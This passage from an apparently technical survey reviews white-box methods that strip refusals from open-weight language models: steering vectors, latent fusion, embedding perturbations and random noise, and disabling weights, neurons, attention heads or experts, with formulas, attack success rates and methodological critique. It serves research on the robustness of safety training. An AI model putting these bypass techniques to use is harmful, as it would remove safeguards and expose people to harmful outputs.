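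The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain these figures. A human check confirmed 94 of 100 replies that the judge had labelled harmful. Stronger steering can make replies incoherent, which limits how far it can raise compliance. On a single weapons prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance reached 18% at $c = 2$, while Falcon3-7B's peaked at 3% at $c = 0.75$ and then fell as its replies became incoherent.

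Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder also gave 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, although many of the features represented innocuous concepts such as brand identity. Of 1,000 features, 817 bypassed refusal on at least one prompt, but the most effective did so on only 35 of the 100 prompts. A developer therefore can't establish that a feature is safe by testing it on a few harmful prompts.

These rates are far below those from ablation, so they matter more to a developer who steers a deployed model than to someone who wants an unrestricted one. But when the team averaged 20 random vectors that had each worked on the same prompt and tested the result on the other 99 prompts, compliance rose about fourfold on average across models. It rose from 5.7% to 63.4% in Falcon3-7B but fell in Qwen2.5-32B.

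A shared component would explain the gain. Suppose each successful vector has a cosine of 0.05 with some effective direction and is otherwise random. Averaging 20 of them keeps the 0.05 but shrinks the random part to about $1/\sqrt{20} = 0.22$, so the cosine becomes

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.22^2}} \approx 0.22.$$

That is more than four times the original value. Successful random vectors may therefore work because they happen to point slightly in a useful direction, as well as because they disturb the model.

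### Steering for harmless purposes

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied a setting in which a developer steers a model to make it more useful and attackers can only send it prompts. They built two vectors from harmless data and tested them on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. One favoured compliant openings over refusals, and the other favoured replies in JSON, a structured data format. Both worked as intended. In Gemma-7B, for example, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 18% to 1%, and the share of valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

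The team then sent the models 400 harmful HarmBench requests in their original wording. The compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's from 0% to 11.5%. When an automated attack rewrote each request, Llama-2-7B's rate was 77% without steering, 95% with the compliance vector and 88.75% with the JSON vector.

The compliance result is unsurprising because that vector, though derived from harmless requests, is a refusal direction with its sign reversed. The JSON vector is the better test of an unintended effect. Its strength isn't fixed because the method sets each activation's component along that vector to the average for prompts that request JSON, much like the affine edit of refusal.

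In March 2026, Li and colleagues tested more models and traits. They steered Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness, and again tested them on JailbreakBench. Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points when requests were plainly worded. With a simple jailbreak template added, some vectors raised the rate by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

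The larger Qwen models generally changed more, but the change did not increase steadily with size. With a template that dictates how the reply begins, the average absolute change was 1.4 points for the 3B model, 13.5 for the 7B, 20.6 for the 14B and 12.7 for the 32B.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues attribute these changes to overlap between the steering vector $v$ and the refusal direction $\hat{r}$. Steering changes an activation's component along $\hat{r}$ by $\alpha\,\hat{r}^\top v$, so refusal should weaken if $v$ points partly against $\hat{r}$ and strengthen if $v$ points partly along it. In five of the six models, the cosine between $v$ and $\hat{r}$ predicted the effect on attack success, with correlations between $-0.92$ and $-0.95$, but it did not predict the effect in Qwen2.5-3B.

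Removing the component along $\hat{r}$ from $v$ reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% in Qwen2.5-3B and by 15–25% in the other models, which suggests that overlap with $\hat{r}$ is not the whole cause. The cosine may therefore be a good indicator of a broader overlap with refusal. Later layers may also add the removed component back, as Wollschläger and colleagues observed with orthogonal directions.

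In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci searched for a better direction to remove. They trained it to restore refusals of harmful requests while preserving the steering effect and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average attack success rate over three steered traits and seven attack conditions.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
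|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the refusal direction undid between 13% and 45% of the increase. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it, or more than all of it, and the models still kept 88–113% of the intended change in behaviour on average. A developer can therefore steer a model and avoid most of the loss of safety.

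The result is weaker evidence about what caused that loss. Removing the component of $v$ along a unit vector $\hat{d}$ is the same as adding a second steering vector, $-(\hat{d}^\top v)\,\hat{d}$. Training rewarded this correction for making refusal stronger than in the unsteered model, and both Qwen models did end up below their unsteered rates. So the correction may add new resistance as well as repair the damage.

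Results on Llama-3.1-8B are more direct evidence against a simple overlap account, which predicts that reversing a vector reverses its effect. With a template that forbids refusals, attack success rose in both directions, by 36.7 points at $\alpha = 1.5$ and by 13.2 points at $\alpha = -1.5$.

The effect of random vectors on refusal is also hard to explain by their overlap with $\hat{r}$. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector's cosine with $\hat{r}$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in magnitude. Korznikov and colleagues found similarly small cosines for the 30 sparse-autoencoder features that weakened refusal most. Overlap thus seems to account for much of the variation between trait vectors in most of the models, but not for every way steering weakens refusal.

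### The first tokens of the reply

Xiong and colleagues propose that steering mainly affects the start of the reply, where a model begins either an apology or an answer. They compared the per-token predictions of steered and unsteered Llama-3-8B on 125 harmful replies written by another model. The KL divergence between the two was largest over the first few tokens and then fell quickly, which fits the evidence that safety training mainly changes the start of a reply.

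However, the test is biased towards this outcome. After the first few tokens, both versions are continuing an already compliant reply, so their predictions could converge even if steering still affected the decision to refuse. The JSON vector would also change the first tokens anyway, because JSON begins with its own symbols.

Some replies fit the explanation poorly. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with the brand-identity feature, the model sometimes opened with a disclaimer that it would not really do what the user asked, and then did it. Overlap and a shift in the first tokens are compatible explanations, because a smaller component along the refusal direction would make an apology less likely.

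### Vectors from narrowly fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, found that a steering vector optimised on a single example could also make harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions more likely.

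Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, computed such vectors from activations instead of optimising them directly. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran it and the original on the same prompts, and averaged the difference in activations. They then added three times this average to the original model's activations. The table shows the percentage of replies to StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests, that were both harmful and coherent.

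| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally the more severe risk, but tripling the difference makes the comparison uneven. In a separate test of different strengths on Qwen3.5-27B, adding the difference at a strength of 1 produced harmful replies 0.3% of the time. The rate peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5 and fell to zero at 5, where only four of the 313 replies were coherent.

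Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the content of the training data matters. But StrongREJECT consists of harmful requests, so these results mainly show a loss of refusal. Dunefsky's open-ended questions come closer to testing for emergent misalignment in its original sense, which is harmful behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Blending a harmful request with a benign one

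A steering vector can also be specific to each request. Xing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Fusion Jailbreak*, pair a harmful request with a harmless one of similar wording and structure, and mix their activations at selected layers and tokens. If $x$ is an activation from the harmful request and $b$ is the matching one from the harmless request, the mixture is

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha b = x + \alpha(b - x), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

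This is steering with $v = b - x$, a vector that differs for every request, layer and token. Because $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1, the result always lies between two activations that the model produced, although the mixture may be unlike any normal activation. The method uses gradients to find the layers and tokens that most affect refusal, and to choose $\alpha$ for each layer. It leaves the other tokens unedited, so the model can still get the subject of the harmful request from them.

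The average attack success rate was 94.1% across four benchmarks and five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. Without a filter that blocked common refusal phrases at the start of the reply, the rate was 86.7%. Pairing each harmful request with a random harmless one reduced it to 27.5%. Most of the attack's success therefore depends on using a harmless request that closely resembles the harmful one, and optimising the mixture is not enough by itself.

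## Perturbing embeddings

An embedding-space attack changes the vectors that enter the first layer without changing the weights, whereas steering and latent fusion change activations partway through the network. Most embedding-space attacks use gradients to search for vectors that make the model comply, though the newest one only adds random noise.

### Why vectors are easier to search than words

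Attackers cannot apply gradients directly to text because tokenization is not differentiable (*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, 2024). Embeddings are continuous, so attackers can perturb them using gradients.

Suppose embeddings had two entries and the vocabulary had three tokens, $A = (2, 2)$, $B = (4, 1)$ and $C = (1, 4)$. The prompt contains $A$, and the attacker wants to lower a loss that is high when the model is unlikely to comply, say

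$$\mathcal{L}(e) = (e_1 - 2.7)^2 + (e_2 - 2.6)^2.$$

At $A$ the loss is 0.85 and its gradient is $(-1.4, -1.2)$. Replacing $A$ with $B$ raises the loss by 3.4, although a linear estimate from the gradient predicts that it would fall by 1.6. The estimate is wrong because a gradient is accurate only for small changes and $B$ is far from $A$. Token $C$ gives an even higher loss. But adding 0.5 to both entries of $A$ gives $(2.5, 2.5)$, where the loss is only 0.05.

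An attack on text therefore has to test many substitutions that don't help. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a well-known search for adversarial suffixes took between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes. Their embedding attack took 600 forward passes and 600 backward passes, which compute the gradients.

The vector $(2.5, 2.5)$ is not the embedding of any token. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, found that the optimised embeddings in a real model also corresponded to no words. A text-only interface accepts words and looks up their embeddings itself, so nobody can send it such a vector. Rounding the vector to the nearest token gives $A$ again, which undoes the attack. The vector is also useless in a different model, since each model has its own embedding space.

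*LARGO* (2025) describes a partial way around this limit. The method optimises a continuous suffix, turns it into text, and repeats both steps until the text works as an attack. The final attack is an ordinary prompt and uses the vectors only during the search.

### The objective and the update

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, append a few adjustable vectors $e_{\text{adv}}$ to the embeddings $e^i$ of a harmful request. They choose a target $y$ of $m$ tokens, which is the opening of a compliant reply, and measure how unlikely the model is to produce it:

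$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P\big(y_j \mid e^i \,\Vert\, e_{\text{adv}},\, y_{<j}\big).$$

The symbol $\Vert$ means that one sequence follows the other. Each step then changes all the appended vectors at once:

$$e_{\text{adv}}^{t+1} = e_{\text{adv}}^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}\big).$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every entry of the embedding moves by the same amount $\alpha$. In the example, the signs are $(-1, -1)$, and a step with $\alpha = 0.5$ moves the embedding from $(2, 2)$ to $(2.5, 2.5)$. Among steps that move no entry by more than $\alpha$, this one lowers the straight-line estimate of the loss the most, by $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Signed gradient descent was the most stable of the five optimisation methods the team tried. In the 2023 paper, Schwinn and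 colleagues needed about ten times as many steps when they used the gradient itself instead of its sign.

The attack does not limit how far the vectors may move, but it leaves the request's own embeddings unchanged because the team expected editing them to overfit the target and damage the text that follows.

An *individual* perturbation is optimised for one request. A *universal* one has to work for all $N$ requests in a set, so it minimises the average loss:

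$$\min_{e_{\text{adv}}}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(e^i \,\Vert\, e_{\text{adv}}),\, y^i\big),$$

where $F$ is the model and $y^i$ is the target for request $i$. Universal perturbations give better evidence about the model. Twenty appended vectors of 4,096 entries contain 81,920 adjustable numbers, which is plenty to force one short sentence out of a model whatever it would otherwise do. Che and colleagues used only universal attacks for this reason. They wanted a success to show an ability that the model already had, and a perturbation tailored to one question might simply encode the answer.

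### Results on refusal

Schwinn and colleagues tested the attack on 520 harmful requests. They optimised each perturbation for 200 steps, checked the model's output every ten steps, and counted a reply as a success if it contained no typical refusal phrase. The table shows the success rates for Llama-2-7B by number of appended vectors.

| Perturbation | What counts as success | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
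|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | The reply at the first step that triggers the target | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| Individual | A reply at any step checked | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Universal | The reply at the final step | 79.4% | 88.5% | 95.6% |
| Universal | A reply at any step checked | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 20 vectors, the individual attack's success rate rises from 68.5% to 100% when success at any step counts. This looser rule is appropriate if the attacker can read every output and keep the best one. But checking 20 outputs against the phrase list also makes it more likely that a useless reply will be counted as harmful.

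Universal perturbations optimised on 130 requests also worked on the other 390, where the final perturbation succeeded 89.7% of the time with one vector and 66.9% with twenty. Perturbations from earlier steps did better than the final ones, which suggests that long optimisation overfits the training requests. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 examples of harmful conversations gave a success rate of 88.8% on the same 390 requests. A universal perturbation matched that after 30 steps and used a quarter of the memory.

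When only the reply at the first triggering step counted, individual perturbations did better on the other three models, succeeding at least 93% of the time, but those models were easier targets. Mistral was a base model and LlamaGuard is a safety classifier. Vicuna is a chat model, but an adversarial suffix attack had already succeeded on it 99% of the time, compared with 56% for Llama 2. Universal perturbations did not do consistently better on these three models. With 20 vectors, the final one succeeded on Vicuna only 71.2% of the time.

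Even for Llama 2, the perturbation may not explain all of the attack's success, because the replies continued from the target opening, and a compliant opening can get past refusal without any perturbation. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that starting the reply for the model raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 27.7%. That paper used different requests and a stricter judge, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how much the opening contributes.

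Schwinn and colleagues looked beyond refusal phrases. A toxicity classifier gave significantly higher scores to attacked replies from every model except Vicuna, and the replies had lower perplexity than normal ones. However, low perplexity is weak evidence of quality because repetitive text also scores low, and attacked models in the 2023 paper sometimes kept repeating one phrase. Neither paper checked whether the answers were correct.

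The same attack can also draw out facts that a model was trained to forget.

### The same search in hidden layers

The embedding is just the starting value of the residual stream, so the search works equally well at a later layer. Let $f$ be the part of the model up to some layer and $g$ the rest. Sheshadri and colleagues look for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes a harmful reply $\tilde{y}$ likely:

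$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

If $f$ only looks up embeddings, this is an embedding-space attack with a size limit $\varepsilon$. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies the same procedure at the embedding layer and at layers 8, 16 and 24.

After each gradient step, the method shrinks $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ if it is longer than that. With $\varepsilon = 2$, for example, $\delta = (3, 4)$ has length 5 and becomes $(1.2, 1.6)$. Without a limit, $\delta$ could equal $f(x') - f(x)$, which would replace the activations of the request $x$ with those of another prompt $x'$. The model would then be answering $x'$, and its reply would not be evidence of how it handles $x$. A success rate for this kind of attack therefore means little without the size limit.

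Sheshadri and colleagues got the best results by perturbing four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer. They changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens. They used these perturbations to train models to keep refusing under attack.

This attack has far more freedom than steering, which usually adds the same vector at every token. For a 30-token prompt and four layers with 4,096 entries per token, it can adjust 491,520 numbers. Xing and colleagues' latent fusion adjusts only one mixing coefficient per edited layer, so its results are more informative about the particular path from a harmful request to a harmless one.

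Che and colleagues compared perturbations of the embeddings with perturbations of layer 5 in Llama-3-8B, using 600 forward and 600 backward passes for each. Across 65 versions of the model that had undergone unlearning, both attacks tended to succeed on the versions most vulnerable to prompt attacks. An auditor could therefore treat a successful internal attack, which takes little compute, as a warning that an undiscovered prompt attack may exist. The correlation was weaker for a private attack by the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the team had not seen. The team found no reliable correlation among nine versions tested for refusal, but nine is too few to rule one out.

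### Editing the prompt's own embeddings

In April, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, tried the edit that Schwinn's team had avoided. They append nothing and instead optimise the embeddings $E$ of the existing prompt, starting from their original values $E_0$:

$$\min_{E}\; \mathcal{L}(E, y) + \lambda\lVert E - E_0\rVert_2^2.$$

The second term penalises large changes. If a reply still contains a refusal phrase, the method starts again from $E_0$ with a longer target, for up to four rounds.

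Changing a request's embeddings could also change its meaning. The team first checked for this by replacing each optimised vector with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. This recovered the original text for every prompt and every model.

That result offers limited reassurance, because even a large perturbation could pass the test. If a perturbation is at right angles to an embedding and $r$ times as long, the cosine between the changed vector and the original is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which is still 0.45 when the perturbation is twice as long as the embedding. In 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated token's embedding would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with the original, although the real margin is smaller because some tokens have similar embeddings. Besides, the model processes the changed vectors rather than the rounded text, which it would presumably refuse.

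The replies are better evidence. Two language models judged each one, and the team counted a reply as harmful only if both agreed. Of 3,360 replies, 63.6% were harmful answers to the original request, the judges disagreed on 13.9%, and 3.4% were safe replies with a refusal phrase. The remaining 19.0% were safe but had no such phrase, and included off-topic answers, repetition, fiction and refusals in other languages. Li, Fung and colleagues infer from the harm labels that about four-fifths of replies stayed on topic, but they did not measure this directly, so the proportion is approximate. The optimisation target also restates the request, which may have helped keep replies on topic.

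The team also ran Schwinn and colleagues' appended vectors on the same prompts. The table gives success rates on AdvBench, measured both by the absence of refusal phrases and by the two judges.

| Model | Appended, phrases | In place, phrases, one round | In place, phrases, four rounds | Appended, judges | In place, judges, four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 69.8% | 47.7% | 70.6% | 46.2% | 78.7% |
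| Llama-2-7B | 40.6% | 21.7% | 59.6% | 49.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 19.2% | 38.7% | 18.3% | 72.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.7% | 62.1% | 88.3% | 18.1% | 75.6% |

According to the judges, editing the prompt in place works better than appending vectors on all four models. It also does better on HarmBench, reaching 37.5–50.0% compared with 16.9–39.4% for the appended vectors. But the in-place method had up to four rounds and the appended vectors had one. After one round, the in-place method's phrase-count score was about the same as that of the appended vectors on Qwen3 and well below it on the other three models. The paper gives no judge scores for the in-place method after one round, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from editing the prompt and how much from the extra rounds.

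The two scoring methods give very different results. For appended vectors on Llama-3.2-3B, the success rate is 82.7% by the phrase list but 18.1% by the judges, because many replies avoided refusal phrases without giving harmful content. For the in-place method on Qwen3-4B, the phrase list instead underestimates success, because many harmful replies contained words such as "illegal", which the list treats as signs of refusal.

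The same flaw probably explains an odd pattern in Schwinn and colleagues' results. They list 12 requests on which attacks on Mistral almost always failed, and all 12 contain the word "illegal" or "legally". A compliant reply that restates the request would repeat the word and be counted as a refusal. Twelve failures out of 520 would give a success rate of 97.7%, the figure they report for universal perturbations on that model.

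### Random noise

Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, dispensed with gradients altogether in an October study. They add independent random noise to every embedding in the prompt:

$$x_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i) + z_i, \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The model then generates its reply with no noise added to the new tokens. If the reply isn't harmful, the attacker draws new noise and tries again.

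The team tested six chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts, with 20 runs per prompt and no system prompt. A language model labelled each reply as safe, unsafe or degenerate (nonsense or unrelated text), and the team then read every reply labelled unsafe. A prompt counted as broken if at least one run gave an unsafe reply. The table compares noise with no attack and with five other methods, one of which switches off individual neurons.

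| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-4-mini | GLM-4-9B | SmolLM3-3B | Mistral-7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8% | 13% | 16% | 56% | 97% | 99% | 48% |
| Latent fusion | 9% | 59% | 49% | 68% | 96% | 85% | 61.0% |
| Suffix search | 44% | 78% | 65% | 77% | 92% | 95% | 75.2% |
| Soft prompts | 58% | 95% | 75% | 88% | 100% | 70% | 81.0% |
| Neuron removal | 87% | 96% | 92% | 93% | 85% | 95% | 91.3% |
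| Refusal cones | 92% | 94% | 96% | 93% | 98% | 89% | 93.7% |
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Soft prompts are the appended vectors of Schwinn and colleagues, and refusal cones are the ablation method of Wollschläger and colleagues.

Noise has a real effect. The unmodified models also had 20 runs per prompt, so repeated sampling alone cannot explain why Llama-3.1-8B went from 8% to 100%. Most prompts also needed few attempts, with an average of 1.8 runs for that model. The noise method's lead over the other attacks is much less certain.

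SmolLM3 and Mistral complied with nearly everything before any attack, so their results are little help in judging which attack is strongest. Without them, the mean is 79.0% for soft prompts and 93.8% for refusal cones, close to the original figures. On Mistral, the other five methods all scored below the 99% it reached with no attack, so either they damaged its replies or Dubey and colleagues' setup did not suit the model. Latent fusion raised compliance in Llama-3.1-8B by one percentage point, and its overall mean was 61.0%, while Xing and colleagues reported an average of 94.1%. The two studies used different models and prompts, but a poorer match between harmful and harmless requests could also account for the gap.

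Noise bypassed Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals on 93 of the 100 prompts within 20 runs. Dubey and colleagues reached the reported 100% by continuing with the other seven, one of which took 160 runs. Counting only the first 20 runs lowers the noise method's mean from 100% to 98.8%, still ahead of refusal cones. According to Dubey and colleagues, more runs didn't help the other methods because those make the same change to the model every time.

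A bigger imbalance is that each new run of the noise method tries a new perturbation, while all 20 runs of a soft prompt use the same one. Soft prompts also benefit from variety. Llama 2's score rose from 68.5% to 100% when any step of the optimisation could count. A fair test would give every method 20 different perturbations, such as soft prompts from different steps or directions sampled from a refusal cone.

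Dubey and colleagues also chose the noise strength for each model by trying several values on a small sample of harmful prompts and keeping the one that produced the most unsafe replies. They do not say that the sample was separate from the test prompts. Tuning a single number is unlikely to overfit much, but the choice of strength matters because the rate of unsafe replies peaks sharply in three of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Weaker noise leaves more refusals in place, and stronger noise produces more degenerate text. Someone with a new model would have to find its peak first.

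In this search, the claim that noise is faster holds mainly for the first success on each model. Noise reached it in less than a minute on every model, about a tenth of the time refusal cones took. Most of the time for refusal cones goes into finding the direction, which happens once per model. After that, the two methods take about as long per prompt.

The paper lists eight cases where only noise succeeded on a given model. Seven are requests for personalised medical or financial advice and the eighth is for sexual content, so noise's extra successes are mostly on milder requests. The introduction also lists prompts about harassment and violence that supposedly resisted every other method in all the models. This conflicts with the table, where soft prompts broke all 100 prompts in SmolLM3-3B.

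### Why noise might weaken refusal

At the chosen strengths, the noise was between 6% and 240% as long as the prompt's embeddings. Dubey and colleagues find it remarkable that models still understood the requests, and the cosine calculation above suggests why they did. Random noise spreads over thousands of dimensions, so a noisy embedding stays much closer to its own token than to unrelated ones, even when the noise is twice as long as the embedding.

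It is harder to explain why the noise impairs refusal more than comprehension. One possibility is that it disrupts the chat template. The team adds the noise to the full embedded prompt, which seems to include the template markers after the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal depends heavily on those few markers. A request of many words, however, may still be understandable when each word is somewhat distorted.

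Korznikov and colleagues got results consistent with this idea using random steering vectors. They left the markers unchanged, and Llama-3.1-8B complied with requests from the same benchmark only 4.6% of the time. But they also added the same vector at every token, worked at a middle layer and used a different judge, so the markers may not explain the difference. Adding noise to the markers alone, and then to the user's words alone, would test the idea directly.

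## Switching off neurons, attention heads and learned features

Directional ablation removes refusals without showing which parts of the network produce them. The residual stream adds together the outputs of many neurons and attention heads, so the refusal direction could come from a handful of them or from small contributions by thousands. Researchers test this by scoring the parts on how closely they relate to refusal, disabling the highest-scoring ones and checking whether the model still refuses.

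### Weights that serve both safety and ability

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored every weight in two Llama 2 chat models. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss that is high when the model finds a given reply improbable. Setting the weight $W_{ij}$ to zero changes the loss by approximately

$$-W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}.$$

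A weight's score is the size of this change, averaged over many replies. The team computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary answers.

Removing the weights that scored highest on refusals stopped the 7-billion-parameter model from refusing, but its average accuracy on six tests of general ability fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, below the score of about 0.38 expected from random guessing. The edit broke the model, but the team counted it as a successful attack because they checked only whether refusal phrases were missing.

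They then removed only weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights this way raised attack success to nearly 100%, with accuracy still above 0.5. A similar edit removed output directions that matter for refusals, after taking out any overlap with the directions most important for ordinary answers. It needed fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions in each matrix, or about 2.5%. One version reached 71% attack success in normal use and 97% with an adversarial suffix, and accuracy stayed at 0.58.

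Editing 3% of the weights can bypass refusal, but other weights may also support refusal. When Wei and colleagues froze the top-scoring 67% of weights and fine-tuned the rest on 100 harmless examples, attack success still reached 89%.

### Neurons

Wei's team used "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their 3% can't be compared with the shares in later studies of whole neurons. In *NeuroStrike*, Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) studied models whose MLPs multiply two sets of activations, called gate and up:

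$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot \phi(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ and $\phi$ are simple functions applied to each entry. For each set in each layer, the team trained a linear classifier to tell about 7,000 harmful prompts from 7,000 harmless ones. They switched off every neuron whose classifier weight was more than three standard deviations above the average.

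That cutoff guarantees a small group, so the main finding is that such a small group has a large effect. Whatever the distribution of the weights, at most 10% of them can lie that far above the average, and in a bell curve only 0.13% do. The paper reports a share of 0.4% of neurons in the edited layers in its main results, but 1.4% for the same cutoff in a later passage.

Across 11 models, attack success on StrongREJECT rose from 12.1% to 76.9%. Excluding two DeepSeek-R1 imitators that already complied with many requests, it rose from 2.0% to 75.3%. The resulting success rates ranged from 41.2% for Gemma-2B to 89.1% for Phi-4. Average accuracy fell by 2 to 6 percentage points on five of six ability tests and barely changed on the sixth.

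The effect of disabling the neurons builds up across layers rather than coming from a single bottleneck. Wu and colleagues also disabled them in stages from the earliest layers onward. Disabling the first quarter raised average attack success to only 15.9%, and disabling the first half raised it to 45.8%. In nine models, attack success was 67.2% when the disabled neurons were chosen from the gate activations and 33.7% when they were chosen from the up activations. Setting either activation to zero makes their product zero, so the difference must come from which neurons the classifiers picked.

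The neurons found in a base chat model also matter in models derived from it. Disabling them in 11 versions that other developers had fine-tuned for purposes such as medicine, finance or Japanese raised attack success from 25.1% to 78.5%. This fits the evidence that fine-tuning leaves much of a model's internal structure in place.

### Attention heads and compensation

Classifier accuracy is a poor guide to which attention heads matter for refusal. Wei's team found that more than half of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat could separate harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, and they can't all be essential to refusal.

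For each harmful request, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled every attention head in turn and picked the one whose removal most changed the model's next-token probabilities. Disabling that one head raised the attack success rate from 4% to 64% on Llama-2-7B-chat and from 27% to 55% on Vicuna-7B. A version that used the same head for a whole set of requests reached 72% on Llama 2. The team reports little effect on helpfulness.

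Their most effective way of disabling a head was to multiply its attention scores by a number close to zero. This makes the scores nearly equal, so position $i$ gives each of the $i$ available positions a weight of about $1/i$. The head still produces output, but that output is close to a plain average over the text up to that point. Shrinking the head's output had less effect.

Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found a similar contrast in newer models. Zeroing the outputs of up to 20 of the heads that attend most to the system prompt reversed at most one of 39 to 50 refusals in each of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Five optimised tokens, which drew attention away from the system prompt in the layers with many such heads, had a 30% attack success rate on Llama 3 and 36% on Mistral, but only 1% on Gemma.

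Srivastava and Panda infer that the rest of the network compensates for a missing head but cannot detect a misdirected one. This compensation is called self-repair. Suppose a head writes 4 units along the refusal direction, and a later head adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 4. Normally the later head writes nothing. If an experimenter disables the earlier head, the later one writes all 4 units and the model still refuses, so the test wrongly suggests that the earlier head did nothing.

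Their result has a simpler explanation, though. Chat models usually refuse plainly harmful requests even without a system prompt, so heads that read the system prompt may not be needed for refusal. The optimised tokens may also have affected more than those heads. Measuring whether later layers write more along the refusal direction after the ablation would test self-repair directly.

Disabling many heads can also change how a model fails to answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that Llama 3 began to give detailed harmful answers after 50 heads were disabled. Qwen instead began to apologise and say it did not understand the question. Such replies rose from 0% with 50 heads disabled to 46% with 200.

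### Experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP with a bank of smaller networks, called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts in a layer and uses only the best few:

$$y = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p_e\,\mathrm{FFN}_e(x),$$

where $\mathrm{FFN}_e$ is an expert and $p_e$ its weight. To silence an expert, researchers set its score to minus infinity. The router then picks the next best expert, so the token takes a different path instead of losing a step.

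*SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that are often active on plain harmful requests but not on jailbroken versions of them. Silencing 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate from 93.6% to 71.6%. In three other models, silencing two to five experts lowered the rate by about 20 percentage points. The paper reports no test of general ability, so part of the drop in refusals could come from damaged replies.

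Getting a model to answer most harmful requests requires silencing far more experts. In *Large Language Lobotomy*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) wrote a harmless counterpart for each of 390 harmful prompts and trained a small network to classify prompts as harmful or harmless using the sequence of experts that the router chose. They ranked experts by their influence on this classifier. Then, for each test prompt, they silenced experts one after another until the model complied or its text became incoherent. The table gives attack success rates for five of their eight models, and the average change on five ability tests.

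| Model | Unedited | Silenced one by one | Share of experts silenced | Same number, random experts | Top 20% silenced at once | Ability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6% | 86.3% | 23.7% | 15.9% | 23.4% | −0.5 |
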